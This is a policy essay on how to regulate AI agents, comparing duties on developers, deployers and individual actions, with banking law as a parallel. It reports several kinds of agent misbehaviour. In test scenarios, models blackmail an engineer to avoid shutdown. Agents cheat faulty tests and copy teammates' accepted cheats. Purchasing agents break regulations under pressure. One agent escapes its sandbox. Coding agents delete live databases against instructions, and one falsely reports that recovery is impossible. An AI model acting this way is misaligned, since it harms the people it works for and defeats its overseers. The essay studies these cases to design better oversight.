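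They also doubt that regulating developers would achieve much. Strict limits on who may possess a powerful model would threaten personal liberty, and might fail without close international cooperation. They would rather see massive investment in protecting critical infrastructure, including by using frontier models to defend it. This seems sensible for power grids and hospitals, but it wouldn't do much for a small shop owner whose AI assistant, running on a downloaded model, paid the wrong supplier.

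## How much of the danger is settled in training

A duty on the developer can address dangers that are already in a model's weights when training ends, but it can't be enough for dangers that depend on the people, tools and data around the model. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI safety is not a model property* that, with a few exceptions, the dangers are of the second kind. The legal researcher Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its deployment. O'Keefe wrote that finding the best level for each measure takes skill, and that blanket statements excluding one level don't help.

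The two positions are closer than their titles suggest, but a lawmaker still needs to know which dangers to address through rules on models, deployments or individual agent actions. This is hard partly because people call a model "dangerous" for three different reasons. Its capability is what it can do when somebody tries to get the most out of it, such as writing a program that breaks into a server. Its tendency is what it usually does in a given situation, such as reporting a faulty test or cheating to pass it. An agent's reach is what it can affect from where it runs, which might be one folder of invoices or a bank account.

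An agent can break into a hospital's computers only if it has the skill, a connection to them, and something that leads it to try, whether a criminal's request or its own way of pursuing a task. Training settles some of these much more than others.

### Capability

In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot published an unusually direct measurement of how training data affects a dangerous capability. Moonshot was preparing to release the weights of a new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and had seen it get steadily better at attacking software as training continued, although nobody had set out to teach it this. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company traced the skill to security material in the model's general training data and to security exercises in a later stage, which rewarded the model for succeeding at tasks. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

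It then tested versions trained with and without the security material on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the core of the Linux operating system. The model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had to make the program run code of an attacker's choosing. The version trained with the material solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the version Moonshot released solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

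The extra training had therefore added about 57 percentage points, and removing the security material reduced that gain by fewer than 10. The failure rate doubled, from about one task in ten to one in five, which might save a particular target but wouldn't discourage a criminal with fifty to choose from. This is good evidence that the capability comes from training and that a developer has only rough control over it. Finding a security flaw presumably takes many of the same skills as fixing an ordinary bug, so a model that learns to program well also learns much of what it needs to find security flaws.

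Moonshot didn't want freely available weights to extend what attackers could do with AI. It defended the release by reporting that Kimi K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. That may limit the added danger, but 81% is a high score for a model that anyone can download.

Developers may eventually get finer control over what a model knows in each deployment. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* described a way of confining knowledge with both helpful and harmful uses to particular modules within a model that can be switched on or off. A vaccine laboratory could use a model with its knowledge of pathogens switched on, while a school used the same model with that knowledge switched off. Training would still create the capability, but whoever controlled the switches would decide which deployments had it, and a law would need to give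 them duties too.

Customers already influence capability through the amount of computing they pay for. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this with Irregular, a company that tests AI models. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, testers usually limit how long an agent can work, because older models got stuck early and gained little from extra time. In March 2026 AISI reported results with a much higher limit of 50 million tokens per attempt. For about 8% of its cyberattack tasks, models succeeded only when the limit rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

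The success rate rose by roughly the same amount each time the budget doubled. If S is the success rate and T is the number of tokens per attempt, then

S(2T) ≈ S(T) + k

where k depends on the model and the tasks. If k were three percentage points, raising the budget from 10 million to 80 million tokens would add nine. Each further gain costs twice as much as the one before, but the sums are still small. At the 50-million limit the average attempt cost about $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60.

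AISI later measured the effect by the longest tasks a model could complete four times out of five, based on how long a skilled person would need. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, one recent model managed cyberattack tasks of about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens and about four hours with 50 million. With fewer than 30 million tokens, no model could finish a simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours. On a test of medical conversations, however, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks the gains are largest when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code to see whether it works.

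Extra computing at the time of use may weaken training compute thresholds less than it first appears. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times (10^1.4) as much computing at the time of use to perform equally well. A developer could stop training at 10^25 operations to stay below the American threshold, but its customers would need about 25 times as much computing per task to match a model trained with 10^26.

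MIRI, a research institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, also finds that models with more training score higher at any budget and that the gains from extra use eventually run out. On AISI's cyberattack tasks, the newest models were still improving at budgets above 100 million tokens, so the gains may continue well beyond the budgets used in ordinary tests.

Training therefore fixes most of a model's capability before anyone deploys it. It determines how much the model can gain from extra computing, and the customer decides how much computing to buy. A duty on the developer can account for that choice if it specifies how the developer must test. AISI recommends reporting scores across a range of token budgets. A single score at 2.5 million tokens might satisfy a loosely worded law without showing most of the capability a customer could get for a few dollars more.

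### Tendency

Most large language models can write a blackmail letter, so the danger of blackmail depends mainly on whether an agent would send one. In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several developers sometimes sent blackmail messages in tests with fictional scenarios, where the agent was given information that an engineer was about to shut it down, along with something embarrassing about the engineer.

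Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, traced this behaviour in the Claude 4 models mainly to their safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of conversations in which the model had no tools. That training had worked for chatbots but didn't carry over when the model was used as an agent. The researchers then gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved in dilemmas involving blackmail, sabotage of research and framing somebody for a crime.

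| Extra training | Amount, in tokens | Misbehaviour in the test dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples, with the AI reasoning about its values | 30 million | About 3% |
| More of those examples | 85 million | About 1% |
| Examples of an AI advising people on their own ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

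The advice examples involved no tools, and a person, rather than the AI, faced the dilemma. Training on them still worked as well as 28 times as much training on near-copies of the test, and it produced the best overall result on a separate, broader audit of the model's behaviour. This is fairly strong evidence that a developer can train a tendency that holds in situations quite unlike the training examples. The quality of the examples mattered a great deal, since the misbehaviour rate was 19% when the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit Anthropic's written principles.

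The experiment also suggests a problem with writing a known test into law, which is that developers could pass it without making their models safer in general. Training on near-copies of the dilemmas improved scores on those dilemmas but not on the separate audits. Anthropic had used some of this training on a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Developers who had to pass a legally required test could train for it in the same way, perhaps without realising that their models might still misbehave in other situations.

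Kutasov and colleagues caution that their tests can't rule out situations in which a model would still act harmfully. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026), from the same company, is more pessimistic. It says that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both accounts can be right, because *Teaching Claude Why* concentrates on the methods that generalised best. But a regulator reading a developer's safety report would have trouble telling whether a particular piece of training had worked that well.

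Lindsey adds that models' tendencies are becoming harder to check. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so an inspector who reads its written reasoning may learn less about why it acted.

Even when training has given a model a tendency to follow rules, ordinary pressures at work can override it. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models play a company's purchasing assistant and choose a supplier of printer toner. The cheapest supplier charged $2,800 and delivered in two days, while the cheapest with an environmental certificate charged $5,200 and took a week. The instructions mentioned a state regulation on such purchases. The researchers varied the regulation's wording and the fine for breaking it, and ran each combination 25 times.

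Across these combinations, the most compliant model chose a certified supplier 89.5% of the time and the least compliant 43.5%. Neither standard safety benchmarks nor the developers' descriptions of their training predicted how often a model would comply. The choice of model mattered, which is consistent with the model-based view, but the information available before deployment didn't show which models would comply most often.

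The setting mattered at least as much. When the instructions only required a certified supplier, Google's Gemini 3 Flash complied every time. When they added that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400, it complied 34% of the time. The company would save the same amount by breaking the rule, so with an audit unlikely, breaking it was cheaper on average. A large fine and a likely audit brought compliance back to 100%. Okamoto and colleagues compare the drop in compliance to a study of day-care centres, where parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they treated it as a price.

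Deadlines had the largest effect. When the employee needed the toner urgently and the fine was small, every model's compliance fell to 9% or less. Adding an instruction to obey all laws regardless of the user's request restored full compliance in only one model, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash. This result probably overstates the problem somewhat, because the deadline test used a softer wording that announced an environmental regulation without ordering anyone to use certified suppliers. A human buyer might not have realized that certified suppliers were required either. Most of the twelve models were also open-weight ones of the kind companies adapt for internal use, rather than the strongest available.

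*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found a similar change in newer models, this time caused by other agents. Vaid gave AI agents programming problems that included a faulty test, which correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade writing code to get around a test and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task honestly. When working alone, 7% of agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated. Vaid then let agents read a shared record of their teammates' work. Of those that saw a cheat the system had accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

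The model's weights and the rule against cheating were the same throughout, but one added sentence could make a large difference. When agents working alone learned that the system accepted any code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. Without that sentence, only 4 of 68 agents with an empty team record did so. A developer that tested Luna alone with the original instructions would have had little reason to expect the higher rate of cheating.

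Rejecting cheats didn't fully stop later agents from cheating either. Vaid had an AI reviewer check each submission, and it accepted only 1 of 172 cheats. The next agents could still see the cheats in the record, nearly all marked as rejected, and 59 of 172 cheated. A warning from an honest agent helped more, but mostly when it came before the system had accepted a cheat. Among agents that saw a warning beside an accepted cheat, 82% still cheated.

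The setting that made Luna cheat nearly every time had no effect on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a teammate's cheat that had been accepted. Vaid suggests that differences in alignment training may partly explain this, but an earlier study by other researchers found that an older Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

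These results show that no single percentage can describe how much of a tendency comes from training. Changing the setting moved Luna's rate of cheating by almost 90 percentage points but did not change Claude Opus 5.5's. Changing the model made little difference when agents worked alone, but a very large difference when they saw a cheat accepted. Training determines how a model responds to the settings its deployment puts it in.

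A duty to test the model could therefore catch more than it does now. Vaid recommends that evaluations let agents see the graded work of other agents, and a developer could also add deadlines, cost-cutting bosses and weak fines. But tests can only include pressures that somebody has thought of, and businesses will keep creating new ones. Okamoto and colleagues conclude that companies also need to monitor each transaction, which comes closer to attaching duties to individual actions.

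Developers still have good reason to fix a bad tendency in the model when they can find one. McDermid and colleagues note that safety engineers worry about "common mode" failures, in which several systems fail in the same way at the same time because they share a design. An aircraft with three identical computers may lose all three to one software fault. Similarly, if thousands of companies use purchasing assistants built on one model, a deadline could lead all the assistants to ignore the same regulation. No single company would see the scale of the problem, but the model's developer could correct it for all of them.

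### Reach

An agent's reach depends mostly on its permissions, which the deployer may change long after the developer has finished testing. Makers of car parts face a similar problem, and McDermid and colleagues describe a safety standard that lets them assess a component without knowing exactly how customers will use it. One of the team advised on a flat electric motor that a car maker might fit to each wheel, to the rear axle, or in some mix of the two. The assessment had to cover every arrangement, which was harder than assessing one actual car. A general-purpose model can be used in vastly more ways than a motor, so its developer can't assess them all.

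Reach also helps explain why the same capability can produce different results. In 2026, an agent running on Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, got out of its test environment during a cybersecurity test. According to Semafor's *Chinese AI model breaks through constraints* (2026), it didn't attack anything once it was out, unlike agents from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that had also got out. But the answers to its test were freely available on the internet, so it didn't need to break into anything to get them. The incident is therefore weak evidence that the agent tends to act safely, because the test didn't show what it would have done if the answers had been on a private server.

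The case also shows that the deployer doesn't fully control an agent's reach. Moonshot's model escaped the test environment it was supposed to stay inside. A restriction that stops a weak agent may only slow down one that is good at finding software flaws, so a more capable agent can have a wider reach without anyone granting it new access. The retailer can decide not to connect the office assistant to its bank account, but can't judge whether the assistant could find another way in. That would take tests of the model that probably only the developer or a specialist evaluator can run.

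A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control over reach and most of its control over tendency. Its main protection is then to limit the model's capability before release, as Moonshot tried to do.

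## When a low-risk system takes a high-stakes action

An agent can gain new abilities long after its assessments are complete. Suppose the software firm sells its office assistant for scheduling and email, and describes only those uses in everything it publishes. The retailer's owner later connects the shop's bank account and lets the assistant pay suppliers without asking first.

This works well for six months. Then the shop owes €48,000 to Harbour Textiles for its winter stock. The assistant searches the bank's list of payees for "Harbour" and picks Harbour Tiles, which laid the shop's floor two years ago. The owner once marked both companies as trusted payees. European payment law lets the bank skip authentication for those, so the money leaves at once. Harbour Tiles is insolvent. The shop has probably lost the €48,000, about a month's wages for its whole staff, and it still owes Harbour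 Textiles the same amount.

### The duties that applied before the payment

The model's developer could have met every duty it had. In the EU, those duties were mostly paperwork unless the model exceeded a compute threshold, in which case they also covered systemic risks such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. Thorough testing might have shown that the model confuses similar company names in, say, one payment out of 2,000. But that error isn't a systemic risk and is far from the catastrophes that the California and New York laws address, so the developer could have released the model without fixing it.

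The assistant wasn't a high-risk system either. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that most agents count as AI systems under the EU's AI Act without necessarily being high-risk. Scheduling, email and paying suppliers aren't on the list of high-risk uses. The software firm could have sold the assistant as a payment tool from the start without changing its class, so the outdated classification in September isn't the only problem. The list covers uses that can harm people's safety or rights, such as deciding who gets a loan, and the amount of money a system can move doesn't affect its class.

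One general duty did apply to the retailer. Under the amendments the European Union adopted in July 2026, companies that supply or use AI systems must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, though they don't have to guarantee any particular level of it. An hour of training might have persuaded the owner to set a spending limit, but it might instead have covered only how to write better prompts.

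No rule about the payment itself filled the gap. California's law on automated dismissals doesn't cover payments, and the American controls on share orders apply only to brokers. The exemption for trusted payees makes sense when a person pays the same landlord every month, but less sense when software chooses from the list, because it can choose the wrong trusted payee.

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act tacitly assumes that a system's risks stay fairly stable over time. The retailer changed the assistant's risks in a few minutes by connecting a bank account.

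### Two deleted databases

Coding agents have already caused losses of this kind. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit's coding agent and had told it to make no more changes without permission. By Lemkin's account, the agent then deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, and wrongly reported that nobody could restore it.

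Lemkin's instruction was only text in a conversation, so the agent still had access to the live database, and no control outside the model blocked the command. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began separating the databases developers experiment on from the live ones, and promised a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything. Separating the databases limits what the agent can reach, so it should help whichever model the agent runs on.

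A second case followed in April 2026 at PocketOS, whose software car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Jer Crane, who founded the company, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. A Cursor coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database and its backups with a single request to Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. The deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

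The agent had been working in staging, a test copy of the system where mistakes should do little harm. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* (2026) reports that the agent used an access token that had broad permissions and also worked on the live system. Railway let one request erase a whole storage volume without confirmation, and the backups were on the same volume. Crane blamed these arrangements more than the model's bad decision.

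Reports differ on the lasting damage. OECD's record mentions significant data loss, while a press report in the AI Incident Database (2026) says the story ended happily thanks to Railway's involvement. Even if Railway recovered everything, PocketOS was lucky, because it had no easy way to restore the data itself.

A coding assistant isn't on the EU's high-risk list, so classification by use would have done no more for PocketOS than for the retailer. A token with narrower permissions would have helped, and so would a confirmation step at Railway, provided that a person had to confirm. If the agent could have confirmed the deletion itself by sending a second request, it might well have done so.

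Railway was best placed to add that step, but it had neither trained the model nor deployed the agent. A law that gave duties only to AI developers and the firms that use their products would not have covered it. The bank is in a similar position in the payment case.

### How often agents do something irreversible

Two bad cases don't show how common the problem is. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls that agents made through its service for outside developers. About 0.8% of the calls, or roughly 8,000, appeared irreversible. About 80% came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required human approval, and 73% seemed to involve a person in some way.

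These figures are reassuring, but they measure something different from the danger in the payment case. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer. By that standard, all eleven of the retailer's invoice reminders were irreversible, although the worst could only have caused some embarrassment. Anthropic also had Claude score the risk of each call from 1 to 10 and averaged the scores for similar actions. Autonomous cryptocurrency trades averaged 2.2, less than the 3.6 for releasing fixes to live web applications. The average for trades could be that low even if one of them was for €400,000, as long as many others were for €40.

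The data have other weaknesses. Claude classified the calls, and privacy rules prevented Anthropic's researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand. They couldn't tell whether a trade was real or part of a simulation, or whether a person reviewed the result later. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where an agent may edit files dozens of times in one task.

The share of tasks that include an irreversible action is probably well above 0.8%. If each call had an independent chance of 0.8%, the chance of at least one irreversible action in a task of 50 calls would be

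1 − (1 − 0.008)^50 ≈ 33%

The true share is probably lower than this, because irreversible calls presumably cluster in certain tasks. An agent that pays suppliers makes one with every payment, while an agent that only edits files may never make one. Anthropic examined each call in isolation, so it couldn't measure this directly.

Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its own coding agent, and found that people check its actions less as they gain experience. Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions users did so more than 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they were still watching but had changed how they supervised.

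That is a reasonable way to supervise an hour-long coding task whose edits can be reversed. It would have been little help to Crane, who had nine seconds, or to the retailer, whose money left the account as soon as the assistant requested the transfer.

For agents built by outside developers, a person was involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex. Anthropic collected all these data between late 2025 and early 2026. It expected agents to spread into riskier work.

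### Six regimes compared by layer

Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, examined how far existing rules reach the things agents do. They compared four bodies of law with two voluntary standards: the risk management framework from NIST, the American standards institute, and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. They divided the operation of an AI system into eight layers, from the data it starts with to the feedback from its actions, and gave each regime a score for each layer:

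- 0 if no provision reaches the layer
- 1 if the regime reaches it only indirectly or through voluntary guidance
- 2 if a general duty reaches it
- 3 if a specific, enforceable duty is aimed at it

The scores for three of the layers show the pattern.

| Regime | Model | Agent | Action | What reaches the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3 | 0 | 1 | The ability to stop the system, and deployers' general duties |
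| India's data protection law | 1 | 0 | 0 | Nothing |
| China's AI rules | 3 | 0 | 1 | The service provider's liability |
| US federal and state law | 2 | 0 | 1 | Controls on trading |
| NIST framework | 3 | 1 | 1 | Voluntary guidance on deployment |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 2 | 1 | 1 | A risk assessment that considers the system's autonomy |

The six regimes score an average of 2.3 on the model layer, 0.8 on the action layer and 0.3 on the agent layer. Only the two voluntary standards score above zero on the agent layer, which concerns the authority that people give the software. Darapaneni and colleagues conclude that none of the six regimes requires authorisation for each action.

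The three writers present the scores as their own reading of the rules and give a reason for each, so that readers who disagree can change a score and recalculate. The American score for actions looks too low, because the SEC requires brokers to block individual orders that break preset limits. That duty is specific and enforceable, though it applies to only one industry. Raising the score from 1 to 3 would lift the average for actions to about 1.2, still only half the average for models. So "none" is slightly too strong, but the general finding seems right.

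Darapaneni and colleagues use the running example of MedScan AI, an invented medical product that looks for tuberculosis and other diseases in chest X-rays. At an Indian health centre with no doctor on duty, it can also book follow-up visits and order a sputum test without human approval for a defined group of low-risk cases. In the EU it would be a high-risk system because it is a medical device that needs an independent check. They think a clinic could still satisfy the AI Act by being able to stop the system, and that the Act would leave open whether the system should have the power to order tests at all. They imagine it reading a note that a patient has declined further testing and ordering the test anyway.

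This criticism is a little unfair to the Act, which would require the provider to manage foreseeable risks. Ordering an unwanted test is an obvious risk for a product that orders tests, and a regulator could ask what the provider had done about it. But the provider might satisfy the regulator with good average results, and nobody would have to check the order for this patient.

Classifying the retailer's office assistant as high-risk, the most obvious response to the lost €48,000, might not stop it from making unchecked payments. The medical device in the example is high-risk and can still order tests without anyone checking.

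### A wider reading of the intended purpose

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, an assistant can count as high-risk if its provider advertises it for almost any use. The assistant in the payment case wouldn't count as high-risk on that basis, because the software firm consistently described it as a tool for scheduling and email.

If the firm had advertised the assistant more broadly, it would probably be high-risk, but only because somebody might use it for something like ranking job applicants. The firm would have to design it for human oversight, and might add a confirmation screen for payments as part of that work. But a firm that thought only about recruitment could meet its duties without considering the bank account. The same reading would also make an equally broadly advertised chatbot high-risk, even if it had no tools and couldn't pay anyone.

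The law firm DLA Piper (2026) argues that the user of a multi-purpose assistant defines its intended purpose by deciding what to do with it, and may take on a provider's duties if that use is high-risk. This is hard to reconcile with the Act, which defines the intended purpose as the use the provider intends. The Commission's final guidelines may settle the matter. It has said it will adopt them by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* (2026). The dispute doesn't affect the retailer, because paying a supplier isn't a high-risk use whoever defines the purpose.

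### A purpose that changes after the sale

Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a company that changes the purpose of a system already on the market becomes its provider if the change makes the system high-risk. The original provider then stops being the provider of that particular system.

The July 2026 amendments specify that the original provider must help the new provider by supplying enough technical documentation to assess compliance, describing the system's known limitations and the ways it fails, and allowing targeted access for testing. This help could be valuable, because the retailer needed to know in March that the assistant confuses similar company names.

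The retailer had no right to such a note, because letting the assistant make payments didn't make it high-risk. The European Commission's draft confirms that a new purpose counts under Article 25 only if it makes the system high-risk. A change can therefore multiply the possible loss without triggering any duty.

The article can also be too harsh where it does apply. If the shop used its assistant to rank job applicants, for example, it would take on a provider's duties and might have to meet them alone. The software firm would normally have to help, but the amended article exempts it if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

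Most software firms will presumably specify this, since they lose nothing by doing so. The shop would then have all the provider's duties but no right to the information it needs to carry them out. A better rule might let the firm refuse responsibility for the new use but still require it to disclose the faults it knows about.

### Classification by permissions

A regulator could instead class a system by the worst thing its permissions allow it to do. Before March, the assistant's worst mistake might have been to email the customer database to a stranger. After the owner connected an account holding €90,000, the assistant could also lose that money. Its class would change on the day the risk changed, regardless of how the product was described.

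This would also give the owner a good reason to limit the assistant. A cap of €2,000 a day would limit the daily loss to that amount, so the law could put the assistant in a lower class. The cap would also have stopped the payment to Harbour Tiles. Purpose-based classification gives the owner no such reason, because a system's purpose is the same whether it can spend €2,000 or €90,000.

Darapaneni and colleagues suggest a vocabulary that could help. They describe an agent's authority as four sets: the data it can access, the inferences it may draw, the tools it can use and the actions it may take. They use these sets to design controls for a particular agent. With MedScan, for instance, an organisation would list the findings on which the system may act. A legislature would also have to decide how dangerous each permission is for every kind of business.

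Classifying systems by the most harmful action their permissions allow would be difficult, since so many useful permissions are dangerous. The assistant could already leak the customer database in January, so a strict regulator might have put it in the top risk class from the start. Most coding agents can run commands on a computer, and a command can delete nearly anything. If every such agent were high-risk, the class would include a large share of the agents now in use and would be little help to a regulator deciding which ones to inspect first.

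Classification by permissions would also miss some systems that the EU has good reason to regulate. The software that ranks nurses for a hospital only reads applications and writes a list. It can't pay, delete or send anything, yet its ranking can keep someone from getting a job. It therefore makes more sense to add permissions to the list of uses than to replace the list with them.

The official record of an agent's permissions may be wrong, too. A register might have listed the PocketOS agent as having access to a test system, when its token also gave it access to the live one. Someone would have to test what the agent could actually reach, and repeat the test whenever a customer connected something new. The software firm could automate part of this by having the assistant's connection screen recognise a bank account and require a spending limit before connecting it.

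### A duty on the payment itself

A law could keep the assistant's risk class unchanged and require a person to confirm any agent's payment above €5,000. Under that rule, the owner's phone would have shown a request in September to send €48,000 to Harbour Tiles. Most shopkeepers would wonder why they owed a tiler that much. If the shop made 200 payments a month and only five exceeded the limit, the owner could reasonably read all five requests.

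An inattentive owner might still approve the payment, so the law could also require evidence from outside the agent. Before releasing the money, the bank or the accounting software could compare the payee's account number with the one on the supplier's invoice. Here the numbers would differ and the payment would stop. The comparison wouldn't help if the invoice was forged and listed a criminal's account number.

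A duty like this would cover some harmless payments, such as €6,000 in rent to the same landlord every month. The law could exempt regular payments of the same amount to the same account, which is narrower than exempting every trusted payee. Owners may resent even a few approval requests, since they gave the assistant payment rights to avoid this work. Experienced Claude Code users often turned approval off, so the law would probably have to prevent owners from doing that for the largest payments.

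The duty would also cover only the acts that legislators had listed. A rule about payments would not have helped PocketOS, which needed one about deleting data. The list could probably be shorter and more stable than a list of uses, because businesses find new uses for AI every month, while the ways they can lose money or data are limited. It would still need regular additions as agents gained new tools.

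A simpler weakness of a limit on each payment is that it doesn't cap the total. If Harbour Textiles had let the shop pay for its winter stock in ten instalments of €4,800, each would have been below the €5,000 limit, and the assistant could have sent all €48,000 to the wrong company without asking the owner.

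## Whether harm can be recognised one action at a time

Suppose a clinic lets its AI agent read patients' files to book follow-up visits, and send email outside the clinic to contact laboratories and suppliers. The agent does each of these dozens of times a day. It opens Mrs Novak's file, then emails the cleaning company that room 4 will need extra disinfecting after her appointment on Thursday. Somebody who saw only the email couldn't tell that the remark about disinfecting came from a medical record. Together, the two actions leaked part of the file, although neither would have looked wrong to someone who checked only that action.

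### Rules that take account of earlier steps

Kaptein and colleagues designed their path-based policies for cases like this. They write a policy as a function:

π(A, P, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]

A is the agent, along with whatever the clinic has registered about it, such as its purpose and owner. P is the agent's path so far. s* is the next step it proposes, including details such as the text and address of an email. Σ is a shared record of what the organisation's other agents have done. The result is the probability that taking the proposed step would break the policy. The same inputs must always give the same result, so that an auditor can repeat the calculation.

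One of their example policies deals with leaks. The clinic gives each kind of data a sensitivity level, say 2 out of 10 for the appointment calendar and 9 out of 10 for patients' files. If the agent has opened only the calendar, an email to someone outside the clinic scores 0.2. If it has also opened Mrs Novak's file, the same email scores 0.9. The clinic decides at which scores the email is sent, held for a person's approval or blocked.

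The permission lists that supporters of action-based rules rely on are a special case of this function. They use only the agent's identity and the type of step, and return 0 if that type is on the agent's list and 1 if it isn't. The clinic can use such a list to allow or forbid its agent to send outside email, but not to forbid outside email only after the agent has read a patient's file.

The check still happens at a single action, just before the email goes out, but it takes more into account. A law could therefore attach a duty to the action and still require the company to consider the earlier steps that led to it.

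Some violations don't appear even in the full sequence of one agent's actions. Kaptein and colleagues imagine a financial firm whose advisory agent sees confidential details of a deal and then delegates a task to an agent on the trading side. Neither agent breaks a rule on its own, so the firm needs a shared record of both agents' actions to detect the violation. A similar problem arises when agents copy each other's cheating, because the cause lies in a teammate's actions.

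The leak policy takes little computation because the software stores only the highest sensitivity level so far and doesn't reread every step. It is also crude, because once the agent has opened one patient's file, every outside email in the same task scores 0.9, even an order for rubber gloves. The clinic could approve each email by hand or raise its threshold to let them all through, which would also let the leak through. A better policy would trace which information went into each email, but this is hard once a language model has reworded the information.

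Adding more policies creates another problem. Kaptein and colleagues combine the scores of all the policies into one:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

If ten policies each assign a 5% chance of a violation, the combined score is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Ten sensible policies might therefore together block a step that none would block alone. Kaptein and colleagues recommend running a new policy for a while without enforcing it, to see what it would have blocked.

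All three writers are affiliated with Kyvvu, a company developing software of this kind. They acknowledge that its scores are severity ratings for now, because nobody has enough labelled records of real agents to turn them into true probabilities. They also note that an agent able to write programs could put the whole leak into one script. The log would then show a single step, "run script", and a policy that depends on the order of steps would have no sequence to check.

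### What banks learned from split deposits

American banking law has dealt for decades with the limits of rules that apply to one act at a time. A bank must report each cash transaction of more than $10,000, according to FFIEC's *Currency Transaction Reporting* (2021), part of a manual for bank examiners. On its own, that rule would be easy to avoid, because a drug dealer with $18,000 could make two deposits of $9,000.

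The law therefore requires banks to add up transactions. The regulation in eCFR's *Aggregation* requires a bank to treat several cash transactions as one if it knows they are by or for the same person and they total more than $10,000 in a business day. All of its American branches count as one bank. FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime agency, gives the example of a customer who deposits $5,000 in cash and another $6,000 later the same day. The bank must report $11,000 if it knows about both deposits.

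The dealer could still come back the next day. Courts in several parts of the country held that splitting cash this way was not a crime, so Congress made it one in 1986, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Structuring*. The offence, called structuring, covers transactions of any size, on any number of days and at any number of banks, if the purpose is to avoid a report.

Purpose has been hard to prove. In 1994 the Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors also had to prove that defendants knew splitting transactions was illegal. Prosecutors had to drop many pending cases, and Congress removed the requirement later that year. Prosecutors must still prove that the person meant to avoid a report, and the amounts alone don't prove it. FFIEC's *Appendix G* says that if a customer deposits $9,900 on Monday and $9,900 on Wednesday, the bank shouldn't assume structuring. A busy café might take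 in that much cash every few days, so the bank may need to look at the account's history and what it knows about the customer.

Adding up transactions should work well for agents. If the €5,000 approval limit applied to the total sent to one payee in a month, the second of the ten instalments to Harbour Tiles would have triggered an approval request on the owner's phone, and the shop would have lost €4,800 instead of €48,000. The period matters, since a daily total wouldn't catch ten weekly payments.

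A ban on deliberate splitting would be much harder to apply. An agent might divide a bill without its owner's knowledge because small payments aren't delayed. A court would struggle to say whose purpose that was. A legislature would probably have to rely on totals for agents, or make the company responsible for split payments whatever the reason.

The bank rules also show how many reports a simple trigger can produce. Banks filed about 21.5 million cash reports and 4.8 million reports of suspicious activity in 2025, according to a letter from lawmakers described by the law firm Orrick (2026). The letter cites a finding by Congress's audit office that law enforcement had accessed only 5.4% of the cash reports. Unread reports may still deter some criminals. But the $10,000 threshold dates from 1970, and inflation has brought many ordinary transactions above it. Lawmakers from both parties were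 still pressing for a higher threshold in July, Roland (2026) reported in *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*.

In 2025 FinCEN and the banking regulators tried to discourage banks from reporting customers as suspicious only because their transactions were near $10,000. FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025) states that such transactions don't, by themselves, oblige a bank to file a report. The bank needs some reason to suspect that the customer is trying to avoid the separate report required for cash transactions above that amount.

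### The arithmetic of rare harm

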